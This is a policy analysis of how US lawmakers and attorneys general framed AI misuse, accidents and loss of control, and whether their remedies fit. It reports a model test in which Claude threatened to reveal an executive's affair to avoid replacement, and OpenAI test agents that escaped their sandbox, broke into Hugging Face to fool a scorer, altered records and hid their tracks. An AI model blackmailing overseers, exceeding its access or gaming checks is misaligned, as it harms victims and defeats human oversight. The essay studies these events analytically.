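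The full report calls the catastrophe "AI-caused" and gives no narrower cause. That might include a terrorist's AI-designed virus, a nuclear war that began with a mistaken warning from an AI system, or an attack by AI agents nobody could stop. But in Mauro's newsletter, Tkeshelashvili describes the same results as being about "the risk of humans losing control over AI", which is only one of the threats the question covered. If the report's description of the question is complete, this is conflation, and a clearer case than anything the report attributes to the officials who answered. It may only have been careless speech at a launch event, but a policymaker who read the newsletter would think that security practitioners had assessed loss of control, when many of them may have had pandemics in mind.

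Of the 56 respondents who gave figures for both the risk of catastrophe and the maximum acceptable risk, 61% put their estimate in the same range as the maximum or a higher one. That is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample, but the press release attributed the view to "a majority of national security experts". Of all respondents, 24% said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

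### *The Matrix* and the Chinese Communist Party

Members of Congress had fewer chances to show what they understood, but they used their own words. On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), opens with the chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, calling for export controls and protection against "authoritarian misuse".

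Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in his opening statement. He said it showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He called this army a form of AGI and said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn". It is unclear whether "which" referred to AGI or China. If he meant China, he had used a film about loss of control to warn of misuse by a government, a slip much like Blumenthal's in July 2023.

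Krishnamoorthi's proposals were more careful. He and Moolenaar had a bill to keep government data out of Chinese hands by stopping federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. He was working on a separate bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. He said no AI should be released until it was known to be safe, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI", which suggests he did not think China was the only danger.

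Krishnamoorthi also asked a more precise question than the senators had asked Altman in 2023. Anthropic had tested a model in a scenario where it could avoid being replaced by letting a fictional employee die. He asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, whether the model had chosen to save itself. Clark first described how the company studies extreme cases, then said "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi suggested that the answer was yes.

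In his opening statement, Clark had clearly distinguished people misusing AI systems from the systems doing things their creators did not intend. As an example of the second danger, he described a test in which the company's Claude model learned that it would be replaced and, in some runs, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Clark called this an accident risk, which is consistent with the definitions used here because the testers could still stop the model. But a listener who thinks of an accident as a breakdown might miss that the model was working against the people in charge of it.

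Clark's first recommendation was stronger controls on exporting advanced chips to China. He argued that American companies could manage these risks at home but not in China. Fewer chips might slow Chinese misuse and accidents with Chinese models, but would not stop an American model from blackmailing its operator. To address that risk, he recommended that the federal government test models for national security risks and for behaviour like the blackmail.

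Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told the committee that the country was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. A few sentences later, he warned about superintelligent systems "in the wrong hands and without guardrails", so his account of the second race also included misuse. He distinguished the two risks when he asked for a classified programme to measure both "loss of control risk and weaponization risk". He also said the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, which was similar to what RAND's participants wanted.

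Another member asked about misalignment without bringing in China. According to *congress asks better questions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Neal Dunn of Florida asked Clark about the blackmail test and about "sleeper agents", models that could behave normally for months before doing something harmful. When Clark suggested that safety testing might help, Dunn said, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". A foreign spy could create a sleeper agent by tampering with a model, or one could result from training that went wrong, so an official who asks about sleeper agents should also ask who, if anyone, put the hidden behaviour there.

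The hearing was about China, so the amount of time members spent on China means little. Moolenaar asked about smuggled chips, André Carson of Indiana about propaganda and deepfakes, and Darin LaHood of Illinois about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Krishnamoorthi's proposals are more useful evidence. He came closest to treating runaway AI and Chinese AI as one problem, but he proposed separate measures for them.

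### A roundtable on "our own destruction"

Ten months later, on 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee invited AI executives, academics and policy specialists to a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, reports a wide range of worries. James Walkinshaw of Virginia feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, which would be careless operation. William Timmons of South Carolina asked whether to outlaw using AI to put someone's likeness into pornographic images, which is misuse. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised AI's energy demand and its use in the war with Iran.

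John McGuire of Virginia worried that a model might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had decided the action was immoral. Such a refusal would be a malfunction to a commander with a lawful order, but a safeguard against misuse to someone worried about an official giving an unlawful one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung described the reverse problem with obedient systems.

None of these members confused one threat with another in the remarks the story reports, and most named a specific problem. The most alarming question, from Eli Crane of Arizona, was also the least specific. He asked whether anyone on the panel believed that, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". His question could refer to a war with China, a weapon made with AI or systems that nobody can stop.

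Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work." That would be a sensible response to misalignment but would do less about a government or terrorist whose model worked as intended. The story doesn't report anyone asking Crane which kind of destruction he meant.

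## How officials described the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

RAND's participants had to imagine AI agents attacking computers without anyone's orders. In July 2026, a real but much smaller attack of this kind took place. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Members of Congress and state attorneys general wrote to Altman about it over the following weeks, and California sued OpenAI in November. These officials mostly asked for remedies that suited the event, but the word they used most for it, "rogue", doesn't distinguish a permanent loss of control from a brief one.

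### What the agents did

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises, using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that was unusually persistent.

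OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that a flaw in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool the check they expected on how each agent had found its answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Stealing answers mattered less, because the agents had already worked out how to produce them.

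The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

METR's researchers examined events only up to 13 July, so they didn't study later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. They also didn't investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

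### Accident or loss of control?

No person intended the attack. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but KQED wrote that they "were not told to leave the building".

The agents weren't doing what their operator wanted. METR found that they described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it would help the shared effort to cheat. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, the break-in is therefore misalignment rather than a mistake, because a system that makes a mistake does not know it is causing harm.

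People stopped the attack, so by the definitions used here it was an accident caused by misalignment. OpenAI was slow to use the control it had because it didn't know its agents were attacking anyone. Closer monitoring could fix that failure, whereas the firm in the hospital story had no way to stop its escaped agents. Human action may not fully explain why the attack ended, though, because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

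The break-in falls short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* interprets that definition as covering only catastrophic and existential risks, and unauthorised access to five datasets is neither. But the EU Code's definition requires only that people can't reliably direct a model, and OpenAI clearly couldn't. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that the Code also lists misalignment and deception among the possible sources of the risk. An official who used the Code's definition could therefore call the break-in a loss of control without being confused.

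Some experts also used the phrase "loss of control". *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, calling the attack "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". His reasons were that no human was in the loop, nobody intended the attack and it did real harm. All three are also true of the hospital's maintenance agent, which a technician switched off. Of Apollo's three bands of loss of control, the break-in looks most like the mildest, deviation, because Hugging Face contained it fairly easily.

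Still, Hobbhahn had good reason to be alarmed. The international report, published five months earlier, had said that AI agents could not operate autonomously for long periods and that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Hundreds of agents had now worked together for days, which made that assessment look out of date.

### The first letters

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Altman on 3 August. They described an accident caused by careless testing, though they didn't use the word "accident". They wrote that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally keep its models from risky hacking and had failed to confirm that its test environment was really isolated. They asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop such tests until it could show that it was able to run them responsibly. The last request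 suited the cause well, because stopping the test would have prevented the attack.

One of the 15 offices then described the event less accurately. The letter had accused OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model. In its press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office used "released" instead, and Dave Sunday warned about powerful systems "released without sufficient safeguards". OpenAI had not released the model. The attack happened during an internal test, but a reader of the press release might think that stricter rules on releasing models would have prevented it. The press release also lists Alaska among the signatories instead of Arkansas, so haste may explain both errors.

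Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, used three descriptions in one announcement. The headline of *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) refers to a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach". In the text, Marshall calls the event an "AI lab leak" and says people face threats from "rogue AI". "Lab leak" is the best of the three because it suggests an experiment that its owners failed to contain. Most people associate "data breach" with a thief, while "rogue AI" makes them think of a machine with its own plans. Marshall's subpoena concerned possible violations of consumer protection law, and an investigation of that kind can deal with a careless company regardless of how he describes the AI.

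Two members of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, the Republican chairman Andy Ogles and the senior Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they describe the models "autonomously attacking Hugging Face" and ask how companies can make test environments more secure. But they also write that people or systems can overcome guardrails meant to prevent "the misuse of AI models", and that these guardrails can get in the way of defenders.

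The remark about misuse is partly justified, though it seems out of place in a letter about agents that nobody had misused. Kahn and Forlini report that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model during the attack because American ones kept refusing its requests. Analysing an attack looks much like preparing one, so safeguards against criminals had hindered the victim. But the agents in July had overcome the barrier around the test environment, not those safeguards, since OpenAI had turned its filters off for the test. Ogles and Ramirez put both kinds of safeguard in one sentence, and a reader could easily miss that only the barrier had failed.

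Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats sent a longer letter on 10 August. They first called the event a "cybersecurity incident" that might involve negligence, and later warned of what it would mean if a "rogue AI model" had acted "in defiance of human commands" (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). They asked for the test logs, hearings and federal guardrails, but didn't say what the guardrails should be.

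Their 23 questions were more precise than their description. They asked why the agent had chosen to attack Hugging Face, whether it had reasoned about avoiding detection or shutdown, and whether any model had left instructions to help later models escape OpenAI's control. They also asked when OpenAI could have halted the attack. An investigator would need the answers to tell an accident from a loss of control, so whoever drafted the questions probably understood the difference.

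### From an escaped agent to a biological weapon

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, connected the break-in to quite different dangers at a hearing a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quotes her as calling it an "unprecedented security incident" in which a model "broke out of the sandbox", meaning a sealed test environment. In her next sentence she said that AI can design viruses, toxins and biological weapons, and she later spoke of what "malign actors" might do. She wanted federal agencies and the national laboratories, with their experts on biological and nuclear weapons, to lead the testing of the most advanced models.

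Cantwell bundled the risks rather than conflating them, since she didn't say that the escaped agents had anything to do with pathogens. Her remedy fits the misuse of biology much better than the event she began with. A biologist can test whether a model would help a terrorist, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their capabilities, so a government laboratory running the same tests would need to contain them better than OpenAI did. The UK's AI Security Institute had a milder problem of this kind during its own tests, when, as Rep. Casar's office notes, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts.

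Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, the witness who answered Cantwell, supported government testing but said each threat she had described has "its own supply chain and ecosystem". He also recommended strengthening critical infrastructure, which would help against a hacker or an escaped agent.

### Lieu's question about bad intent

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, also used the accident to warn about misuse, but with a better argument. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) wrote on 14 August that the model wasn't malicious and "was just trying to finish its homework", which he thought should scare readers more. He drew the lessons that AI models will stop at nothing to complete a task, that a sandbox built to contain one had failed, and that the model had acted without malice. He then asked, "What happens when someone gives an AI model bad intent?"

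Lieu links the threats correctly, although this may look like Blumenthal's July 2023 mistake of mixing up superhuman AI with biological weapons. Lieu says "someone", so the bad intent comes from a person, and he never suggests that a criminal was behind the July attack. He uses an accident only as evidence of what the models can do, which matters for both threats. If agents could break into a company that nobody had told them to attack, a criminal could probably get similar agents to do it on purpose.

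Lieu's remedy is less clearly linked to the threats. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so if a model poses a catastrophic risk, though it is unclear whether the July break-in would have qualified. A developer's switch would help against a criminal who uses the model through the developer's service, but not against one who has a copy of the model. A sandbox would not help against either criminal, since neither would put an agent in one.

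Even in July, a switch might not have helped much, because OpenAI didn't know at first that there was anything to switch off. Lieu doesn't mention the delay, so readers could think the company had no means of stopping its agents. He also complains that Washington had to improvise an export-control order in June. That order was a response to weak safeguards against misuse, but he uses it to argue for a switch that would cover every threat.

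METR's report, published 12 days later, made the homework comparison look weaker. The agents were more like a child who breaks into the teacher's office to see how she marks than one finishing an assignment. Lieu says that if his son had $4 for milk that cost $5, he would come home without milk, whereas an agent lacks common sense and might rob a bank. METR's evidence suggests a different problem, because the agents recognised that the attack was wrong and took part anyway. Clearer instructions about what was off limits might not have stopped them. Lieu distinguishes an innocent model from a criminal's model, but leaves out a model that knows what its operator wants and does something else, even though nobody gave it bad intent.

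### What changed after METR's report

Casar sent Altman another, more specific letter on 2 September. It gave METR's figures and blamed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" (Casar, 2026). He pointed out that agents had first reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the company let the tests continue. Casar no longer referred to a "rogue AI model", as he had in his first letter. He still asked whether OpenAI would pursue AI that improves itself before the company had guardrails against another such event, which shows that he was also thinking about systems harder to control than these.

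Casar wrote that agents had tried to alter their records "to avoid detection", which is wrong, or at least simplified. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The altered records might mislead a human investigator whatever the agents' aim, but an agent that hides from its operators is closer to a loss of control than one that cheats on a test.

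Blumenthal went further in that direction in a letter of 9 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), accusing OpenAI's agents of a campaign to evade the company's safeguards and monitoring. Besides METR's report, he had evidence from researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers said the agents had used anonymity tools to hide their tracks. Blumenthal also complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was, by the company's own account, harder to monitor.

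Blumenthal did not repeat his 2023 mistake, and wrote nothing about terrorists or pathogens. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had "escaped containment", and asked whether technical changes to Astra would make its agents' reasoning harder to oversee. He proposed mandatory independent auditing, which suits the problem because he believed OpenAI had restricted what METR could see. This was an improvement, though the comparison is not entirely fair, because in 2023 he was speaking without a script about something that hadn't happened, while in 2026 he could use a detailed investigation and his staff had time to check the wording.

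Josh Hawley, Blumenthal's partner in the 2023 hearings, opened his own investigation that month. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that he called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and said its models had gone "rogue". Describing the company and its models separately was useful, because a reckless developer and a misaligned model can both contribute to the same accident. Hawley sent Altman 16 questions and asked for internal documents.

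But Hawley also tied the break-in to human extinction. According to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, he said he would look into both the hack and claims that new AI products could threaten humanity's existence, and asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" He didn't say whether he meant an accident like July's or a permanent loss of control. Liability is a sensible remedy for the accident because there is a victim to compensate and a company to pay. The threat of liability could also make a developer more careful about a permanent loss of control, but nobody could collect damages if humanity went extinct.

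### California's two meanings of "loss of control"

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, the kind of structural cause that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look for.

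This is a good description of an accident that was someone's fault. Krueger's objection to the word "accident" does not apply to it, because Bonta's lawyers explain what OpenAI should have foreseen.

The lawyers were less careful with "loss of control". They say that OpenAI admitted it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", and later quote current and former employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The first passage refers to escapes from a test and the second to a permanent disaster, but the lawyers don't explain the difference. It may help their case if a judge sees each incident as a smaller version of the disaster. Xinhua adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

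OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri instead spoke of "misaligned model activity" and said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His description makes the break-in sound like a technical problem for the whole industry, whereas Bonta's lawyers make it sound like one company's negligence. Both accounts can be true, because the models pursued goals that OpenAI hadn't intended and OpenAI failed to contain or monitor them.

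Bonta asked the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. These remedies suit the accident the lawyers described because they would give the company a reason to test more carefully. They would do much less to stop an agent that had already escaped permanently.

### More exact accounts, but vague labels

| Official | Threat described | Main remedy | Does it suit the July accident? |
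|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell, July | Escaped model, biological weapons, malign actors | Government-led testing | Only partly |
| Ogles and Ramirez, July | Autonomous attack, with a remark on misuse | Briefing on safer test environments | Yes |
| 15 attorneys general, August | Careless testing | Stop the tests until they are safe | Yes |
| Casar, August and September | "Rogue" model, then security failures | Logs, hearings, federal guardrails | Yes, but the guardrails are vague |
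| Lieu, August | Accident without malice, then misuse | Ability to shut models down | Yes, once someone notices |
| Blumenthal, September | Agents evading safeguards | Mandatory independent audits | Yes |
| Hawley, September | "Rogue" models, recklessness, extinction | Documents and answers on liability | Yes, but not extinction |
| Bonta, November | Foreseeable result of unsafe testing | Court orders and penalties | Yes |

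The break-in made officials' accounts more exact. Casar and Blumenthal described particular failures and asked about particular safeguards, which no senator had been able to do in 2023. This was mostly because investigators had supplied the facts, but the officials used them sensibly. For example, nobody in the table proposed checking customers' identities to prevent another such escape, which would have been a sign of confusing loss of control with misuse.

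The phrase "loss of control" appears less often in these documents than one might expect. Bonta's lawyers used it repeatedly, but neither Casar nor Blumenthal used it in their letters. Blumenthal could easily have done so, because his 2025 bill with Hawley defined the term very broadly. Worries about control also predated the break-in. Hawley published *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) on 9 June, a month before the attack, though the article was also about jobs and data centres.

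"Rogue" became a common term. Expert witnesses in 2023 had applied it to bad actors as well as AI systems, while officials in these documents used it only for AI systems and their actions. That removes one source of confusion, but the term still covers both an agent that a technician can switch off and one that nobody can. Casar and his colleagues asked when OpenAI could have halted the July attack, and that question is more useful for classifying it.

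## The policies of June to December 2026 and the threats they would stop

Between June and December 2026, the US government restricted two AI models and set up a secret system for testing others. Members of Congress also made five proposals on the most capable models, including the AI Kill Switch Act. Several of these policies only partly fit the threats their supporters described. Most of these gaps have a plainer cause than confusion, such as a missing legal power or a proposal drafted before the event its sponsors cited.

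### Seven tools and three threats

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) complains that the media call all of them "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue systems. It suggests asking which harm a bill addresses, what should guide its design and which actor it targets. The table below shows which harms seven common policy tools can stop, using the three hospital attacks as test cases.

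| Tool | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Partly: they can keep a model from foreign spies, but not from criminals at home | Hardly: a licensed customer can still make mistakes | Hardly: an agent can escape from a computer in its own country |
| User screening | Yes, unless the criminal has a copy of the model | Hardly: a careless contractor passes an identity check | Partly: a cloud company may refuse to rent servers to an agent |
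| Pre-release testing | Yes: experts can check whether a model helps with weapons or hacking | Partly: tests find some faults, but not a customer's later carelessness | Partly: tests may reveal the danger, but a system can escape during one |
| Incident reporting | Partly: it warns the next victim | Yes: other companies can fix the same fault | Partly: it helps if early incidents are small |
| Shutdown powers | Partly: they cut off the developer's customers, but not people with their own copies | Yes, once someone notices | Only while the developer can reach every copy |
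| Liability | Partly: it gives developers a reason to add safeguards | Yes: a victim can claim from a company | Partly: it encourages care, but the damage may exceed what any company can pay |
| Development limits | Partly: nobody can misuse a capability that nobody has built | Hardly: existing models already make mistakes | Yes, if every capable developer obeys them |

No tool works well against all three threats. Reporting, shutdown and liability work best against accidents because they depend on someone still being able to learn from the failure, stop the system or pay for the damage.

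*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also argues that different risks need different defences. A model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email filters. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that relying on keeping models from people who would misuse them is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society.

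Patching the hospital's server is this kind of resilience, but it protects less fully against escaped agents, which can search for an unpatched server elsewhere as long as they are running.

Experts don't agree on a best tool either. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a Delphi study for RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked the same 24 US specialists to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures over several rounds of questions. The specialists rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. As the rounds went on, they grew more sceptical that most categories were feasible, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

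The study is a poor guide to which tool suits which threat. Romanosky and colleagues asked about "catastrophic AI-caused harm", which they defined to include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A specialist who thought audits useful against loss of control but useless against terrorists could give only one rating. The ratings also depended on what seemed feasible in January and February 2025, and politics has changed a good deal since then. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December 2026 a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

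A policy's poor fit to a threat is therefore not enough to show that its sponsor was confused. We would also want evidence that the sponsor claimed the policy would address a threat it can't affect, and that they had the power, time and votes to pass a better one.

### A trade law against hackers

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

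The government feared misuse. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let users find software flaws and see how to exploit them. Lutnick's letter referred to military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters story cited in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

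A rule about foreigners fits foreign spies well enough, but its wording didn't cover an American criminal who wanted to lock a hospital's files. It stopped that criminal too only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign customers from its American ones. If Anthropic was right about other models, a spy could have used a competitor's, which is the brittleness Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A similar order to OpenAI would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in a month later, because OpenAI itself was running the agents involved.

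Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce had often sent these notices, known as "is informed" letters, to companies that sell chips to China.

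Commerce's use of export controls against an AI model was new in at least two ways. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill already before Congress, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce had none.

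The government had few other legal options. Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled goods, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had dropped the Biden-era rule that was to create the entry for model weights, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that, without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have been able to act only through private orders to single companies.

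The order was hasty, which made it worse. At first it kept the models even from organisations that defend critical infrastructure, which might have used them to find flaws before an attacker did. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

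Another possible explanation is that the government was hostile to Anthropic. The Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or trying to crush a company it disliked. Hostility could explain why only Anthropic received a letter, but not why the letter relied on export law. Neither explanation involves confusing one type of risk with another. Officials described a danger from foreign hackers and used a law made for foreign adversaries, though it applied awkwardly to a chatbot.

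### A secret benchmark for hacking

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on testing new models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order requires the security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to fall under a voluntary review.

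A model's hacking ability is a reasonable trigger for the review, since a criminal could exploit it and an agent might need it to escape. But a model could score poorly on the benchmark and still help a terrorist make a pathogen, or hide its behaviour from its developer. The review also concerns a model's release, and OpenAI's agents escaped before that stage.

The review's weak legal form has little to do with how officials saw the threats. The order expressly declines to create "mandatory governmental licensing", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have required licences anyway without an existing or new statute to authorise them.

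Bargaining inside the administration also shaped the order. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, reports that Trump refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days for the review, and that the final order allows 30. The post describes the result as a win for officials worried about safety and a loss for the wing around David Sacks, a Trump adviser who opposed such rules.

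The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary in name only. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates asked the government to release the details, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for them. Until the government publishes the framework, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers look at anything besides hacking.

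### The text of the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others as a service and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover a laboratory that had built a powerful model but not yet sold access to any model, or a company that only published its models for download.

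The Department of Homeland Security would make rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, the secretary could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. A company that ignored an order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Companies could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

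The bill has four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

| Covered incident | Nearest threat | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | An early form of loss of control, or misuse if a person does it | None |
| Conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend | Accident, and perhaps misuse | At least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
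| A system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Misalignment | None |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | Misalignment | None |

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

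This is almost exactly the definition of misalignment used here. It is much easier to meet than the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt or control to be hard to regain. A chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking, against its developer's wishes, could meet it.

The hospital's maintenance agent is harder to classify. It was pursuing the goal its operator gave it, finding weak spots, when it attacked the live server by mistake. On one reading of the definition, this was not a loss-of-control scenario, because the agent did not pursue an unintended goal. On another, the examples extend the definition, and the case counts because the agent disobeyed instructions in a hospital, which is a high-stakes setting. The word "including", which introduces the examples, doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

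There is a good practical reason for the low bar, though it may look like conflation. If the bill required control to be almost impossible to regain, the secretary could act only when an order had become useless. The drafters may have chosen a low bar for this reason, or borrowed from the equally broad definition in the 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal. Either way, the name is misleading, because a developer would have to report every flattering chatbot as a loss of control. Officials could then overlook a serious case among the reports.

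### An attack that the user wanted

Suppose the criminal from the hospital story used a model covered by the bill. The agent did just what the criminal asked, but the developer would never have approved. Whether this is a loss-of-control scenario depends largely on who counts as the "operator", a term the bill doesn't define.

If "operator" means a business that runs a service, the criminal is only a user. Neither the developer nor the operator wanted a ransom, so the agent pursued an unintended goal, and the law would count the attack as loss of control even though the agent obeyed the criminal perfectly. If "operator" means whoever sets an agent to work, as in the hospital cases, the criminal is the operator. The goal was then intended, and the attack doesn't count.

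The text partly supports both readings. One clause requires companies to notify "each operator or user" of a shutdown order, so the drafters apparently thought of operators and users as different people, which favours the reading that covers the attack. But the bill also lets the secretary identify accounts that risk either a covered incident or "a violation of law or the terms of service", and companies must be able to suspend those accounts. The drafters would have had little need to mention violations of law separately if every crime committed with a model were a covered incident. The wider reading would also count a single fraudulent email as a loss of control, so the narrower one seems somewhat better.

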